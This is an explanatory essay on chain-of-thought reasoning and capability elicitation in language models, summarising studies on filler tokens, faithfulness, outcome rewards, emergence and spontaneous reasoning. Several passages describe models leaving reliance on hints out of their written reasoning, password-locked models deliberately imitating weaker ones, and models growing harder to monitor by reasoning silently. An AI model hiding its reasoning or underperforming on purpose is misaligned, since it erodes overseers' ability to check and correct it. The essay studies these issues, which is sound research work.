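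The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. The training format explains much of this result, which weakens the case for calling it self-taught reasoning. Every sample named a target variable at the top, listed some related variables and ended with the target. A model that continued this pattern would write useful steps without having been trained to reason. Ordinary text may well have a similar effect, though the study's worlds are far simpler. Prystawski and colleagues also averaged over ten generated chains for each prediction, and the error was high with very few chains.

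This account fits questions that combine separate facts, such as the one about France, but it explains little about the card example, where the model could have learned everything about swapping and still have too few layers to work out the answer.

### Dots in place of words

If a chain of thought helped only by giving the model more tokens to work with, its words might not matter. But writing dots instead of reasoning steps did not improve LaMDA's answers. Li and colleagues' theory suggests that this is because a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Each dot does give the layers another position at which to work, which could help with calculations that run in parallel.

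In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a problem to test this. The model receives a list of digit groups and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. The model has many combinations to check, but each can be checked independently.

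"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports experiments on a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch. On lists of twelve groups, each with three digits, the model reached 100% when it could write a row of dots as filler before answering. Models trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to chance, despite five times as many passes over the training data. In a second task, counting matching pairs in a disguised list, the scores were 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a real chain of thought. The filler in this task was the disguised input repeated, with dots in between.

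The model learned to use the dots only with help from real working, which appeared in half of its training examples in a form that a model could carry out in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed around 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, training on working whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help it use the dots either. Pfau and colleagues also point out that dots cannot take a transformer beyond TC⁰, so no number of dots should be able to replace the written rows in the card problem.

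At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from filler. That has changed. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models with published weights. Neither had gone through special training to use filler, though the prompt included five examples that contained it. The best results were:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
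|---|---|---|
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |
| Last letter of an indirectly described name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Add two facts, such as atomic numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well when placed between the question and the answer. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

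Brauer and colleagues could also see some of this work. They translated the model's internal state at each filler position into the tokens it most resembled, then had another language model interpret those tokens. This recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. When the model was adding two facts, the first number tended to show up early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually in the filler but the sum was missing.

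Copying the internal states from one question's filler into another's sometimes made the model give the first question's answer. This happened in only 13% of cases for a sum with one fact, but it is strong evidence that the model uses what it computes in the filler. The pattern looked more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like written steps. A large model can therefore do some multi-step work while processing meaningless text, although DeepSeek V3 still got 39% of the equation problems wrong even with filler.

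### Reasons the model leaves out

A chain of thought written in proper sentences can also mislead by leaving out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues put a misleading feature into the worked examples of a few-shot prompt, such as the correct option always being (A). According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the models produced plausible explanations that did not mention the feature.

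Reasoning models do this too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in prompts and examined cases in which the models relied on them. The written reasoning often disclosed this reliance less than 20% of the time, though the rate was substantially higher in some settings.

Training may be one reason for such omissions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when an ordinary chat model writes out its thinking on request, training has pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, just as it has the rest of the model's writing. An explanation in which the model admits to copying a hint would presumably look worse than one in which it works through the problem.

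These experiments show that a chain of thought can be incomplete, but they do not show that the written steps have no effect on the answer. A student who peeks at the answer key and then works towards that answer may still need the working to reach it. To find out whether the steps affect the answer, researchers have to alter them.

### Training that bypasses the steps

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at that point, and checked how likely it was to give the answer it would have given after the full chain. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, averages the differences:

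CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here T is the length of the chain, pₖ is the probability of that answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A score near zero means cutting the chain short makes almost no difference.

A second measure, sufficiency, tested whether the written steps contain enough to reach an answer. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, received the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. If it gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

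The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. In geometry, the trained model wrote out real calculations and used them. On a task that required rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

To see whether the model needed the reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct training did as well as training with reasoning or slightly better, by about five percentage points on average. Where either measure was high, training with reasoning did about 18 points better. This comparison is more convincing than the measures alone, because causal importance can also be low when a model finds the answer early in its chain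 and spends the rest checking it.

To fix the problem, the team took eight puzzles on which both measures had collapsed and first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy also rose. Rewarding either measure directly also made the reasoning more useful and easier to check, without lowering accuracy. These experiments used small models and short puzzles, so they don't show how often frontier models write reasoning they don't need.

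### Answers without written steps

As models improve, they can also do more reasoning before they write anything. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues compared how pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect this ability. They found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls. Some changes to the model's design also improved this reasoning.

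Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how much a reader can learn from the chain, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading it.

The link between perplexity and the ability to work silently complicates any attempt to trace where reasoning comes from, because this ability grows as a model learns to predict text, even if nobody trains for it. The forum user draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the relationship is consistent enough for every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

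OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may illustrate the trend. draganover's commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* describes it as much better than its predecessor at getting things done without a chain of thought. The commentary also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers more than once before producing a token. If the report is right, looping effectively makes the theorems' fixed stack of layers taller, so Astra could follow more card swaps before it had to write anything down.

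### Whether to call it reasoning

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A sceptic can accept that definition and still deny that a chain of thought is reasoning, because the text may contain logical steps while the answer comes from somewhere else, as apparently happened on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles. Success on hard problems does not settle the question, since a model could reach a correct answer with or without using the written steps. According to the magazine, a team at Apple called the reasoning of such models an "illusion" because their accuracy collapsed on some surprisingly simple problems, and models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

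The case that written steps contribute to the answer is strongest for problems too long for one pass through the layers, because the model has to store its intermediate results somewhere and the text it writes is the obvious place. Observers can also learn a lot about the model from this text, which would be odd if the steps had no role in producing the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that longer chains make monitoring easier.

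It seems reasonable to call written steps reasoning when the answer depends on their content, but not when the model would have given the same answer without them. By that standard, the same model can reason in writing about geometry but only appear to do so about grids of numbers. If a model writes longer solutions after training, it has not necessarily learned to reason better. To find out, its developers would need to train a second copy to answer directly and check whether it performs worse.

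## What it means for a model to have a capability

Eight worked examples in a prompt roughly tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, and nobody retrained the model. Researchers usually call such a gain elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability it already has. The argument for this description has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prompt did not change PaLM's weights.
2. With the prompt, PaLM solved more than half of the problems.
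3. A model's capabilities depend only on its weights.
4. So PaLM already had the capability before anyone wrote the prompt.

The first premise is true, though it depends on what counts as the model. A commercial chatbot comes with hidden instructions, content filters and a sampling procedure, all of which its owner can change without touching the weights. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights alone. They treat everything else, including the prompt and the sampler, as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects a vase. They admit that this is largely a convention. A tester may as well count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every test, but in PaLM's case only the prompt varied.

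The second premise is a measured result, and lucky guessing can hardly explain it, because GSM8K questions require a numerical answer and are not multiple choice.

The third premise is harder to defend, because a prompt carries information. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to do so, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. Their example is translating single French words. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

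"Let's think step by step" easily passes this test. It is about seven tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 it can carry at most about 110 bits of information. Writing down the answers to 1,000 test problems takes about 6,600 bits if the answers are spread evenly between 1 and 100. The sentence cannot contain the answers, and it seems too short to contain a general method for word problems. Eight worked examples are long enough to contain such a method, but on GSM8K the single sentence produced most of the gain that they did.

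When a person decides that a problem calls for written steps, the model still has to solve the problem, but it doesn't have to recognise that steps are worth writing. That is a separate ability, and the prompting experiments gave no evidence that PaLM had it.

The conclusion therefore holds only in the sense that PaLM's capability was latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. The classification depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. PaLM's average performance on word problems was poor over the prompts that people ordinarily wrote in 2021.

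### What counts as an attempt

A model can lack a capability even if it reliably succeeds at the relevant task under at least one set of background conditions, though according to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers assume that such success is enough. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but this is not evidence that it can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a test can also succeed reliably without the ability the test is meant to measure.

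Their remedy borrows from an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. For a model, the definition becomes:

> A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X over a suitable range of questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the explanation clause, without claiming that models have intentions. They also propose a test for it that looks only at behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at X if

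- the output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to X, and
- the output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter to X.

If a model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that has to output 57 whatever the numbers are fails this test because its answer never changes. A model that answers 56 to the original question and 57 when 23 becomes 24, however the questions are phrased, is making an unsuccessful attempt at addition.

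To evaluate a model, a tester first defines success, then asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every output that fails a test of whether the model was trying. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. This conclusion is less trustworthy if the tester discarded most of the outputs.

This explains why prompts and samplers belong among the background conditions. A model whose score falls at a higher temperature has the same weights as before, just as someone who can spot a forged Ming vase keeps that ability in a dark room. Harding and Sharadin conclude that comparing two models fairly may require a different prompt for each. Testers could rig the prompts, and the clause about trying is meant to prevent this.

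With the dictionary prompt, for example, a model that looks up words will change its answer when the French word changes, so it passes the first condition. Now suppose the tester edits the dictionary so that *chien* means "cat". The question hasn't changed, so the answer should still be "dog", but a model that relies on the dictionary will say "cat". The experiments that put invalid reasoning into chain-of-thought examples were in effect the same check, and the models mostly still answered correctly.

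In Harding and Sharadin's account, few-shot examples mostly get the model to try the intended task rather than another. A chain of thought raises the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does the opposite of few-shot prompting by making the model attempt such requests less often. The model can usually still carry them out, as people show when they find a prompt that gets around the refusals.

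Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a new model, since fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a model that starts from the old weights. Success after fine-tuning is therefore only indirect evidence about the original model, and that evidence is stronger when less fine-tuning was needed.

The test for trying cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. It is also hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input matters, which leaves little to vary for the second condition. It has trouble, too, with a model so thoroughly trained to refuse that no prompt gets it to try. Harding and Sharadin concede that such a model seems to have lost the ability, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The test works well for arithmetic and school mathematics, where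 it is easy to change the numbers or the wording separately.

### Why failures prove less than successes

A model that succeeds reliably under one reasonable prompt has the ability. Failure doesn't show that the ability is missing, because another prompt might have worked and nobody can try them all. Greenblatt and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A tester without the password would see only the weak answers.

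Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model so little information. Training on demonstrations from one part of a task also unlocked the rest, and sometimes unlocked abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations were not too poor.

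The researchers had trained these models not to display their abilities, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary models have undiscovered abilities. They do show that a prompt-based test can be far off, and that a little training is a much more thorough test. If a model still fails after many prompts and some fine-tuning on good demonstrations, it probably lacks the ability. Occasionally a mathematical proof can give a definite answer, as the theorems about transformers do for some calculations without written steps.

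Success can also be weak evidence of a capability, since a single correct answer may be luck and a high score may come from memorised questions. Successes establish an ability only if they are reliable and persist when the question is changed.

### Abilities that appear with size

Any claim that large models can do something small ones cannot has to rely on the small models' failures as evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these "emergent" abilities, including chain-of-thought prompting itself. For three-digit addition, a typical case, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

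When a model fails a test, the reason can be hard to identify. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the steps in a chain of thought. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

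accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a five-token answer this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models' accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition stayed low and then jumped as the models improved. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would need correcting, the errors fell steadily, with no jump. When they kept accuracy as the measure but tested on more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: whether the output matched the target exactly, and whether the model gave its highest probability to the correct option.

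Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answer rose steadily with size while their accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since multiple-choice tasks show jumps too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports their view with results from two large multiple-choice exams. It plots performance against pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) instead of model size, and finds a tipping point even with continuous scoring. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

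The two sides mostly disagree about how suddenly abilities appear, which matters a great deal for forecasting them but less for deciding whether a given model has one. A model that gets 70% of the digits right has clearly learned something about addition, so it would be wrong to call the ability absent. But one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so someone who needs correct sums would be right to say that the model cannot add.

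Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent" on other grounds. They point out that in physics it applies when a simpler description of a system is enough to predict its behaviour, not when something is sudden or surprising. An engineer, for example, can predict what flowing water will do from its pressure and total mass, ignoring the individual molecules. By analogy, a language model's ability would be emergent only if the network had formed a simpler internal description of the task and used it. The signs they look for include a reorganisation of the network as it grows, compressed representations, new building blocks for encoding regularities, and success on tasks unlike those in training. Most of these can't be detected from a test score alone.

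Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. Quartz is an example of the first, because its piezoelectricity comes from how simple atoms bond, and nobody designed the atoms to have that effect. A language model is an example of the second, because it gets its abilities by absorbing an enormous amount of structure from human text. The more that text already contains, the less remarkable it is that the model can reproduce it, and they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it. This seems to be the most useful part of their argument for judging self-taught abilities, because it applies however sudden or impressive the behaviour is.

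They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, a term they reserve for solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. In this sense, a calculator is very capable but has no intelligence. The objection concerns how a model solves problems rather than how many it solves, so better scores would not resolve it.

### Emergence without instruction

Researchers also call an ability emergent when nobody specifically trained the model to have it, whether or not it depends on the model's size. Three-digit addition appeared as models grew, but researchers asked for it in every prompt. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board that nobody had asked for, and the claim didn't involve comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues consider this provocative evidence,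 though they cite a later study that described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics".

"Without instruction" can mean that the prompt does not ask for the behaviour, that the training data contains no examples of it, or that training does not reward it. A model that writes out its working when the prompt does not ask for it may well have seen examples of this in its training data.

### Random text and lucky guesses

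A program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10^235 chance of writing a particular 50-token solution. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write a correct solution to every problem in GSM8K. If producing an answer at least once were enough to show a capability, the program would have every capability that text can express.

Harding and Sharadin's test rules the program out because its output does not depend on the question, and someone else has to recognise the correct solution among the nonsense. A language model's output does depend on the question, but the model also gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of samples, search and training. They call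 these behaviours the model's accessible support. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only after many samples, and others are behind "barriers" because the model would first have to get through a series of unlikely steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar distinction with two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable.

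Whether a model counts as having a capability can depend on how many attempts it is allowed, and evaluators have to choose that number. One success in 200 attempts may be enough for a programmer who can test each answer automatically, but useless to someone who needs a single answer.

Li and Liu use the idea to separate elicitation from creation when a model goes through further training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the training rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result has a simple formula:

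q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of the original responses are correct, correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of each correct response by e⁵, or about 148, and after rescaling about 60% of responses are correct. A test with one attempt per problem would show accuracy rising from 1% to about 60%, even though the original model already produced those correct responses once in a hundred attempts. No reward could have raised the probability of a correct response if it had originally been zero.

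Li and Liu call this kind of gain elicitation. They call it creation when training brings new behaviours within reach, for example through search, tools or new information. The type of training does not determine which of the two occurs, since imitating good enough demonstrations can give a model something new, and reinforcement learning may only make its existing behaviours more common.

### Ten examples or ten million

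If a model fails at a task but succeeds after training on ten examples, it presumably had most of the skill already, because ten examples can hardly teach something like long division from scratch. If it needs ten million examples, they probably taught it the skill. This judgment should rest on the smallest number of examples that would have worked, since a developer who trains on ten million may never have checked whether ten would have been enough.

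Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measurement. They start from the fact that a model which gives the correct answer probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so surprising answers cost more. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits its answer costs. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

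EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th example just before training on it, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The result, called the excess description length, measures how much the model has learned from the training examples that helps it with new ones.

Two models can perform identically before training and identically after it, yet absorb very different amounts of information. Suppose both answer questions with four options, starting with guesses at 2 bits per answer and ending at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 bits after a single example, so its total over ten examples is 2 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.9 bits. Subtracting 10 × 0.1 leaves an excess of 1.9 bits. The second improves evenly over 1,000 examples, averaging 1.05 bits per answer, so its total is 1,050 bits and its excess is 950 bits. By this measure,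 the second model absorbed 500 times as much information as the first.

Less than 2 bits could be enough to bring out a whole skill because, as Donoway and colleagues explain, an example can show a model which of its existing skills to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example rules out two of these readings without teaching any arithmetic. Early examples may also teach only the format of the answer, so they recommend scoring just the answer itself.

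Experiments support the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and that one example often elicits a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still hardly enough to store a new skill in full.

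These criteria don't give an exact boundary between having a capability and lacking it. Excess description length depends on the training algorithm, and a real task can mix skills the model has with others it lacks. A model that needs a few thousand examples to learn a task could be learning one missing step in a procedure it otherwise knows.

### Four questions about a bootstrapped capability

"Bootstrapped capability" is not an established term. A workable definition is a capability that an earlier version of a model lacked and a later version gained from its own attempts, without outside demonstrations. Four questions help to decide whether a case qualifies:

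1. **Who asked for the behaviour?** It could be a user's prompt, a developer's choice of training tasks, or nobody.
2. **Where did the examples come from?** People or a stronger model may have written them, or the model may have produced them itself. Worked solutions in the pretraining or mid-training text count too.
3. **Who checked the results?** An answer key does not show a model how to solve anything, but it does tell the model which attempts to repeat. A vote among the model's own answers gives it less outside help.
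4. **Could the earlier model already do it?** The answer should state the prompts, the number of samples and any light training that the testers tried.

The answer to the second or fourth question can disqualify a case. If the examples came from outside, the model did not bootstrap the capability, and if the earlier model could already do the task, the model did not gain a new one. The first and third questions concern how much help the model had, which is usually a matter of degree. A capability can still be bootstrapped even if a developer chose the tasks and a program marked the answers.

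The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it requires proof that something was absent. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models with reinforcement learning, and the models improved by learning from their own attempts. An observer who had tested them beforehand with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the models had taught themselves to program.

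## Step-by-step reasoning that nobody asked for

When PaLM solved word problems with a chain of thought, a person had decided that the problems needed one. Within a year, chatbots were writing out reasoning steps without being asked. Reasoning is spontaneous if the model's input contains no request or cue for it. The input is all the text the model receives, including text the user never sees. A worked example, the phrase "step by step" or the opening words of a solution would make the reasoning prompted.

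A base model may reason spontaneously in some of its continuations of a question, because some of its training text contains such reasoning. A chat model may do so nearly every time, because its developers trained it on step-by-step answers. Other reasoning looks spontaneous but is prompted by someone other than the user. A company can request steps in a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), in a template wrapped around each question, or through a setting for how much effort the model should make. For example, the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero told the model to think before answering.

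### Chain-of-thought decoding

Under greedy decoding, base models tend to answer a question directly. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked at what the models would have written if they had started differently. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, works as follows:

1. Put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, with no examples or instructions.
2. Take the k most probable first tokens of the reply, usually ten, and start a separate continuation from each.
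3. Extend every continuation greedily.
4. Find the final answer in each one, for instance by taking the last number, and measure the model's confidence in it.
5. Keep the continuation with the most confident answer.

The confidence score is the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂).

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the model answers "64", giving "6" a probability of 0.97 and the runner-up 0.01, then "4" a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up 0.03. The gaps are 0.96 and 0.92, so Δ is 0.94.

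One of their test questions concerns a man buying 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs only 60% of that, so the total is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. Google's base model PaLM 2 Large gave these continuations, among others:

| Rank of first token | What the model wrote | Answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price alone | 60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The price alone | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | A sentence stating the price | 60 | 0.058 |
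| 8 | A sentence stating the price | 60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Full price, discount, then total | 64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Wang and Zhou also tried adding up the confidence for each answer. For these five continuations, the totals are 0.177 for 60 and 0.994 for 64.

The gap is a good indicator of written steps. In the first 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the most confident continuations contained a chain of thought. Choosing the most confident continuation solved 72% of these problems, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the continuation with the highest overall probability solved only 37%, so the model did not generally assign the highest probability to its reasoned solutions.

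Wang and Zhou report these results, in which "year parity" means saying whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year:

| Model | Test | Greedy (%) | Chain-of-thought decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, base | GSM8K | 34.8 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Several-step word problems | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 |
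| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | GSM8K | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | Year parity | 62.2 | 73.5 |

PaLM 2's 63.2% is close to the 67.8% its instruction-trained version scored with greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling did much worse. Base Mistral reached only 12.9% on GSM8K with a vote over ten samples, because it tends so strongly to open with a bare answer that few samples begin any other way.

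Correct chains were harder to find on artificial tasks. When PaLM 2 had to follow a coin through two possible flips, the method raised its score from 70% to 94%, but with four flips the score rose only from 48% to 55%. The model wrote out the flips one at a time but lost track of the coin. In long arithmetic expressions, it tended to work from left to right and ignore the order of operations. Even so, its score on the hardest expressions rose from 0% to 16%. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM 2 could usually produce a correct chain of one or two steps but struggled with three or more. They think few-shot examples teach the model how to solve such tasks, whereas in school mathematics the examples mostly bring out an ability it already has.

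### Whether choosing a branch counts as asking

Wang and Zhou present their method as a way to see what a model can do without human teaching. They have a good case for latent capability. The branching rule is the same for every question and contains no hint about how to solve it, and the method selects an answer without using an answer key.

Branching on the first token gives weaker evidence of spontaneous reasoning. PaLM 2 would have answered $60 if nobody had made it start with its tenth choice of token. Forcing that token is an intervention, much like starting the reply with "Let's think step by step", and the method then compares ten attempts where an ordinary user gets one. People also chose the question format, the place to branch and the rule for finding the answer. Prompting for reasoning sometimes works better than branching. With the "step by step" sentence and a single continuation,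 PaLM 2 scored 75.1% on GSM8K, compared with 63.2% with branching, though Mistral scored only 17.5% when prompted the same way.

The experiment also left open where the reasoned continuations came from, since neither Google nor Mistral had published the models' training text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues could investigate this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) because they used Olmo 3, whose training data are public. They looked for one opening that worked for every question, instead of trying ten for each. They collected 20 likely openings, sampled answers to 30 problems with each, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, this was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%.

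The word "okay" contains no advice about mathematics, but it opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test whether this explains the word's effect on math performance, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of those data and repeated the mid-training. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its replies started with "Chicken". A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening, and responded to it by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets.

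The original cue, "Okay", still worked after the edit, probably because the model had already learned it in pretraining. The researchers could stop it from working only by giving the word another use, which they did by also putting it in front of questions in the training text. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. In a further experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The model then scored 17% when told to "Think duck duck goose" and 15% when told to "Think step by step".

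These experiments are the best evidence so far of where a base model's unprompted steps come from, and they count against calling the behaviour self-taught, at least in Olmo 3. Its training data contained many worked solutions, and the opening led the model to continue in the same style. The result may not hold for models trained on fewer such examples. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B was effective.

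Base models also differ in how readily they reason without a special opening. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for habits such as checking results and setting subgoals in models' solutions to olympiad problems. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B showed these habits strongly before any reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B rarely enumerated cases or verified results. A researcher who saw only a trained Qwen model could easily credit the training with habits the base model already had.

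### Chatbots that reason by default

ChatGPT made spontaneous reasoning familiar. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave it questions with nothing added, and on arithmetic it usually wrote out its working anyway. Adding "Let's think step by step" therefore achieved little there, but it still made a large difference on some other tasks:

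| Task | Question alone (%) | With "step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| Several-step word problems | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| Joining last letters | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 27.7 | 58.9 |

The same sentence had roughly quadrupled GPT-3's score on GSM8K the year before. When the researchers ended the question with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", a prompt for a bare number, ChatGPT's GSM8K score dropped to 44.0%. The steps evidently still helped, but ChatGPT no longer needed to be asked for them.

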